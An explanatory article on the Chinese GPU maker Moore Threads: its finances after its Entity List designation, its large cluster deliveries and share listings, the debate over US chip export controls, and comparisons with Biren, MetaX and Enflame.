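Moore Threads kept growing after the United States put it on the Entity List. Its revenue rose from 124 million yuan in 2023 to 438 million in 2024 and 1.51 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 1.74 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, and its net loss shrank to 11.6 million, according to TechNode's *China GPU maker Moore Threads plans Hong Kong listing* (2026). It made a net profit of 37.7 million yuan on revenue of 3.29 billion in the first nine months of the year. The company had not expected to make a profit before 2027, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026).

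### Fast growth, thin profits

Excluding one-off items, Moore Threads still lost 131 million yuan in those nine months. *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* (卜, 2026) points out that operating costs slightly exceeded revenue. The company's profit therefore came from investment gains and "other income", the line where Chinese companies usually record government grants. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, fell from about 62% to 54% in a year. The half-year and nine-month figures together imply a margin of only 50% in the third quarter. Expensive supply could explain the fall, but so could discounts for large customers.

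Cash is a bigger worry. Operations had used 3.31 billion yuan by September, including 1.49 billion in the first quarter. That total is slightly more than the company's revenue for the period and over two fifths of what it raised in its share sale. Much of the money went into inventory, which grew from 1.33 billion to 3.36 billion yuan, enough for about thirteen months at the third quarter's rate of sales. Moore Threads says it is stocking up to meet demand and to keep its supply chain stable. Some of the stock is probably held in case the company is cut off from supplies again, which would make it a lasting cost of the Entity List designation, but some may be cards that customers have not yet accepted.

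The growth rates can also mislead, because when a company sells whole clusters, one customer's delivery date can sharply raise or lower a quarter's revenue. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost 19 times as high as a year earlier, mainly because the third quarter of 2025 had brought in only about 83 million yuan, compared with about 700 million in the first half of 2025 and about 720 million in the last quarter.

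On 6 December 2026, Moore Threads (摩尔线程) disclosed its largest delivery to a single cluster. *关于面向大模型训练的20,000卡全功能GPU产品交付及智算集群点亮进展的自愿性披露公告* (2026), an exchange filing, reports that the company has delivered 20,000 MTT S5000 cards and that the customer has installed them and switched them on. The unnamed customer ordered through server makers and distributors and will use the cluster mainly to train large models. The company gives no price and warns that further orders are uncertain.

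Each S5000 has roughly half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, so the cluster matches about 10,000 H100s in peak speed. Moore Threads' first KUAE cluster, from December 2023, matched about 100, so capacity grew a hundredfold in three years. However, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024.

In September 2026 Moore Threads and JD Cloud, the cloud business of the retailer JD.com, announced a plan to build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs for training and running AI models. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) relays the company's statement that no leading Chinese AI cloud provider has used domestic GPUs on this scale before. The state-run newspaper gives no price or completion date. Moore Threads would have to supply five times as many cards as it did for the cluster it disclosed in December.

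### Money from the stock market

Investors have given Moore Threads the means to attempt this. Its shares began trading on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, on 5 December 2025, and closed that day 425% above their issue price. *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%* (Dina, 2026) put the gain at 420% in August 2026, so investors who bought at the first day's close had made no profit after eight months.

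The price then fell by more than a third within a month. On 7 September it dropped by 20%, the most the exchange allows in a day, after holders of more than 10 billion yuan of shares became free to sell them. The JD Cloud announcement on 9 September did not stop the fall. The next day the price reached its lowest point since the share sale, according to 刘 (2026), in *上市首日开盘涨188%！燧原科技中一签浮盈超13万元*. At that low, Moore Threads was still worth about 171 billion yuan, more than 110 times its 2025 revenue.

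The company also wants to sell shares in Hong Kong. Its board approved the plan on 7 August 2026, but shareholders and regulators still had to agree, and 钛媒体's *摩尔线程：筹划发行H股股票并在港交所主板上市* reports the company's warning that the sale might not happen. 苗 (2026) reports in *科创板上市八个月后 摩尔线程筹划赴香港IPO* that Moore Threads' stated reasons are international expansion, recruitment and better governance. Caixin had instead pointed to the need for capital, an explanation the cash figures support. *摩尔线程拟赴港上市 上半年营收同比增长147%* (财新网, 2026), from Caixin's Chinese-language site, adds that chip designers are also competing for internet customers.

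### How US policy both hurt and helped

The Entity List designation made Moore Threads' chips harder to produce, while other US rules helped the company sell them by keeping better chips from its customers.

After the performance limits of October 2023, Nvidia offered Chinese customers a slower chip, the H20, which the US restricted in April 2025. In July Nvidia announced that it would resume sales, and within days two Shanghai competitors of Moore Threads presented new flagship processors, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chip Unicorns Enflame, MetaX Unveil Next-Gen Chips* (2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider exports of the much faster H200 case by case, under conditions that are likely to limit the numbers greatly, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. The repeated changes may matter to Chinese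 buyers as much as the limits themselves, because it is hard to plan a data centre around a chip that Washington may ban or release during construction.

Beijing has also pushed buyers toward domestic chips. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September 2026, the industry ministry called for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more accelerator cards, and for more work to adapt computing infrastructure to domestic chips. Yang Delong, chief economist at the fund manager First Seafront, says Chinese firms are increasingly turning to domestic suppliers. Chi (2026), in *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, quotes him crediting demand for running AI models and heavy spending by cloud providers, neither of which depends on US rules.

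Nobody has separated these causes convincingly. Moore Threads' sales collapsed in the third quarter of 2025, just as Nvidia was preparing to sell the H20 again. Customers probably did not go back to Nvidia, since officials discouraged it, clusters have long lead times, and Moore Threads' sales recovered the next quarter.

Moore Threads has a gross margin above 50%, although its main AI card is far slower than Nvidia's. In an open market, buyers would normally demand prices that left a much smaller margin. This suggests that many of them have few alternatives, a situation to which the US and Chinese governments have both contributed.

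### The case that the controls worked

Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in December 2025 that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia and that the US should therefore keep its controls. On this view, the controls succeed if Chinese chip companies make fewer and worse chips at greater expense than they otherwise would, even if the companies don't go bankrupt.

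Moore Threads fits this argument fairly well. It has lost its main source of wafers, its next gaming chip is overdue, and its best AI card is still well behind Nvidia's. With unrestricted access to TSMC, it could have spent the money now tied up in prepayments and inventory on engineers and newer manufacturing processes.

The argument about volume rests mostly on Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. In September, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argued that the supply of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei's output more than foundry capacity would. If Huawei cannot get enough of either, smaller customers such as Moore Threads will presumably struggle too.

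But these estimates describe 2025, and capacity can change quickly. Kessler himself warned Congress not to take too much comfort from his number. China's memory industry is also growing, and the US has hesitated to restrict it further. CXMT, the Chinese memory maker best placed to replace foreign suppliers, was among the companies awaiting Entity List action in June 2026, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). A government committee had approved new names, but the US had not updated the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

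Moore Threads' inventory also weakens the volume argument, since a company with more than a year's worth of goods in stock does not appear to be short of supply. It could still lack one component, such as memory for thousands of processors or processors for the memory it holds, and the total value of the stock would not show this.

Moore Threads also had weaknesses before its designation, such as poor drivers and heavy losses, that are easy to blame on the Entity List. A three-year-old GPU designer would have trailed Nvidia in any case. The designation's effect should be judged against how Moore Threads would have fared without it, and even then the company might have failed for other reasons.

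### The case that they backfired

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors the motive and government support to develop faster.

Moore Threads is a good example for him. It was short of cash and customers in November 2023, but it then raised billions of yuan from investors and found buyers for an AI card that few of them would have chosen over an unrestricted Nvidia chip. Revenue from those buyers pays for the next chip. Their engineers also find faults and adapt software to MUSA, help that a startup with no large customers cannot buy. In the long run, this shift of software to MUSA may be the most serious harm the controls do to the US, since CUDA has been one of Nvidia's strongest defences against new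 competitors.

Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022 and would probably have favoured local suppliers even without export controls. That is a stronger objection to Huang's argument than his commercial interest in selling to China. A protected market can also keep weak companies in business. If several of them split scarce wafers, memory and engineers, the industry may progress more slowly than it would with one or two strong firms.

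Huang's complaint is also mainly about the limits on Nvidia's sales. A government could keep Moore Threads on the Entity List and still let Nvidia compete with it in China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended something like this in July 2025, saying the US should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. That approach would leave Moore Threads with fewer wafers and stronger competition.

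McGuire would reply that every Nvidia chip sold to China adds to China's computing power immediately, whatever it does to Chinese chipmakers later. The debate is mainly about which of these effects matters more. People most worried about the AI systems China can train in the next few years have reason to restrict both Nvidia's sales and Moore Threads' supply, while people more worried about an independent Chinese chip industry in ten years may want to restrict only the supply. Moore Threads' history fits either concern, because the company is much stronger than in 2023 but still far behind Nvidia.

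### Biren, MetaX and Enflame

Comparing Moore Threads with similar companies is the natural way to look for the effect of the Entity List. The Chinese press groups it with three other chip designers: Biren, which BIS listed the same day, and MetaX and Enflame, which apparently have never been listed. Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX and Enflame had sent TSMC deliberately weakened designs in late 2023 to stay within the performance limits. Weakening its designs would not have helped a company under a footnote 4 designation, which covers chips of any speed.

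| Company | On the Entity List | Access to manufacturing | Revenue | Reported job cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Since October 2023 | Main wafer supplier stopped deliveries; new foundry unnamed | 124 million yuan in 2023, 438 million in 2024, 1.51 billion in 2025 | Under 10% of about 1,000 staff, November 2023 |
| Biren | Since October 2023 | TSMC needs a licence; current foundry unclear | Up 207% in 2025 | Unclear |
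| MetaX | Apparently never | Sent TSMC a weakened design in late 2023 | 562 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, up 75% | 200 staff, February 2025 |
| Enflame | Apparently never | Sent TSMC a weakened design in late 2023; has a manufacturing partner in Shanghai | 301 million yuan in 2023, 722 million in 2024, 990 million in 2025 | Unclear |

Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame have all sold shares to the public. MetaX listed on the STAR Market twelve days after Moore Threads, Biren began trading in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026, and Enflame joined the STAR Market on 11 September. *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing* (Chan, 2026) reports that MetaX has also filed for a Hong Kong share sale, which it hoped to complete by the end of 2026. Moore Threads and Biren could evidently still raise money from investors while on the Entity List.

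Job cuts at MetaX, another Chinese GPU startup, help test the explanation Moore Threads' staff heard in 2023. Chinese media reported in February 2025 that MetaX would lay off 200 people to improve its finances before its share sale. That is at least twice as many as Bloomberg's source expected Moore Threads to lay off, and MetaX was not on the Entity List. Chinese GPU startups evidently cut jobs for ordinary financial reasons too, which supports the view that the designation was only part of the cause at Moore Threads.

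Revenue is much harder to compare. Between 2023 and 2025 Moore Threads' revenue grew about twelvefold and Enflame's a little over threefold. The Entity List designation is very unlikely to have made Moore Threads' revenue grow almost four times as much, so other differences between the companies must matter more.

Moore Threads and Enflame differ a great deal. Moore Threads makes graphics chips as well as AI products and offers compatibility with Nvidia's CUDA. Enflame designs only AI chips and writes its own software, because its founder Zhao Lidong thought compatibility would make the company a permanent follower. 上海人民广播电台's *国产AI芯片企业燧原科技登陆科创板* (2026) also reports that a Shanghai state fund led a 2 billion yuan investment in Enflame in 2023, during an industry low point. Tencent is a shareholder and a customer. Such support could easily outweigh a year or two of better access to a foundry.

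BIS listed Moore Threads and Biren because they were developing advanced chips, and it may have judged them more capable than their competitors. If so, they could have grown faster despite the designation.

MetaX and Enflame also faced controls. They had to weaken their chips in 2023, and in November 2024 the US told TSMC to stop making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers generally. Their advantage over Moore Threads at TSMC may therefore have lasted only about a year. Moore Threads' designation could also have affected them indirectly, by sending them customers who doubted that Moore Threads could deliver or by making their own investors nervous. With only four companies, a statistical comparison cannot separate these effects.

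### Revenue and technical progress

Even a perfect comparison of revenue would be a poor measure of chip quality, because a company can raise its revenue by selling large numbers of modest chips. 每日经济新闻's *国产AI芯片企业燧原科技登陆科创板，上市首日高开188.37%* (2026) reports that Enflame sold 64,900 cards and modules in 2025 for 856 million yuan, or about 13,000 yuan each. An H100 costs more than ten times as much. Enflame's sales also grew quickly in 2026, but it lost 632 million yuan in the first half of the year, according to 第一财经's *中一签赚13万！燧原科技上市首日高开超188%* (2026). Moore Threads lost 11.6 million yuan over the same months on higher revenue. The smaller loss does not mean that Moore Threads' chips are better, since the two companies sell different products and spend their money differently.

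Revenue can also rise when a company's technology has not improved. If the US blocks exports of a better Nvidia chip, or a Chinese ministry favours domestic ones, Moore Threads can sell more of the same card at the same or a higher price. Engineers might also greatly improve a chip that the company then cannot manufacture in quantity, in which case revenue might not rise.

Better evidence would come from the manufacturing process, the share of working chips on each wafer, and above all the results of long training runs. The new 20,000-card cluster could provide some of it. Its owner, which has not yet made its name public, would need to publish how much text the cluster processes per day, how much electricity it uses and how often faults interrupt the work.
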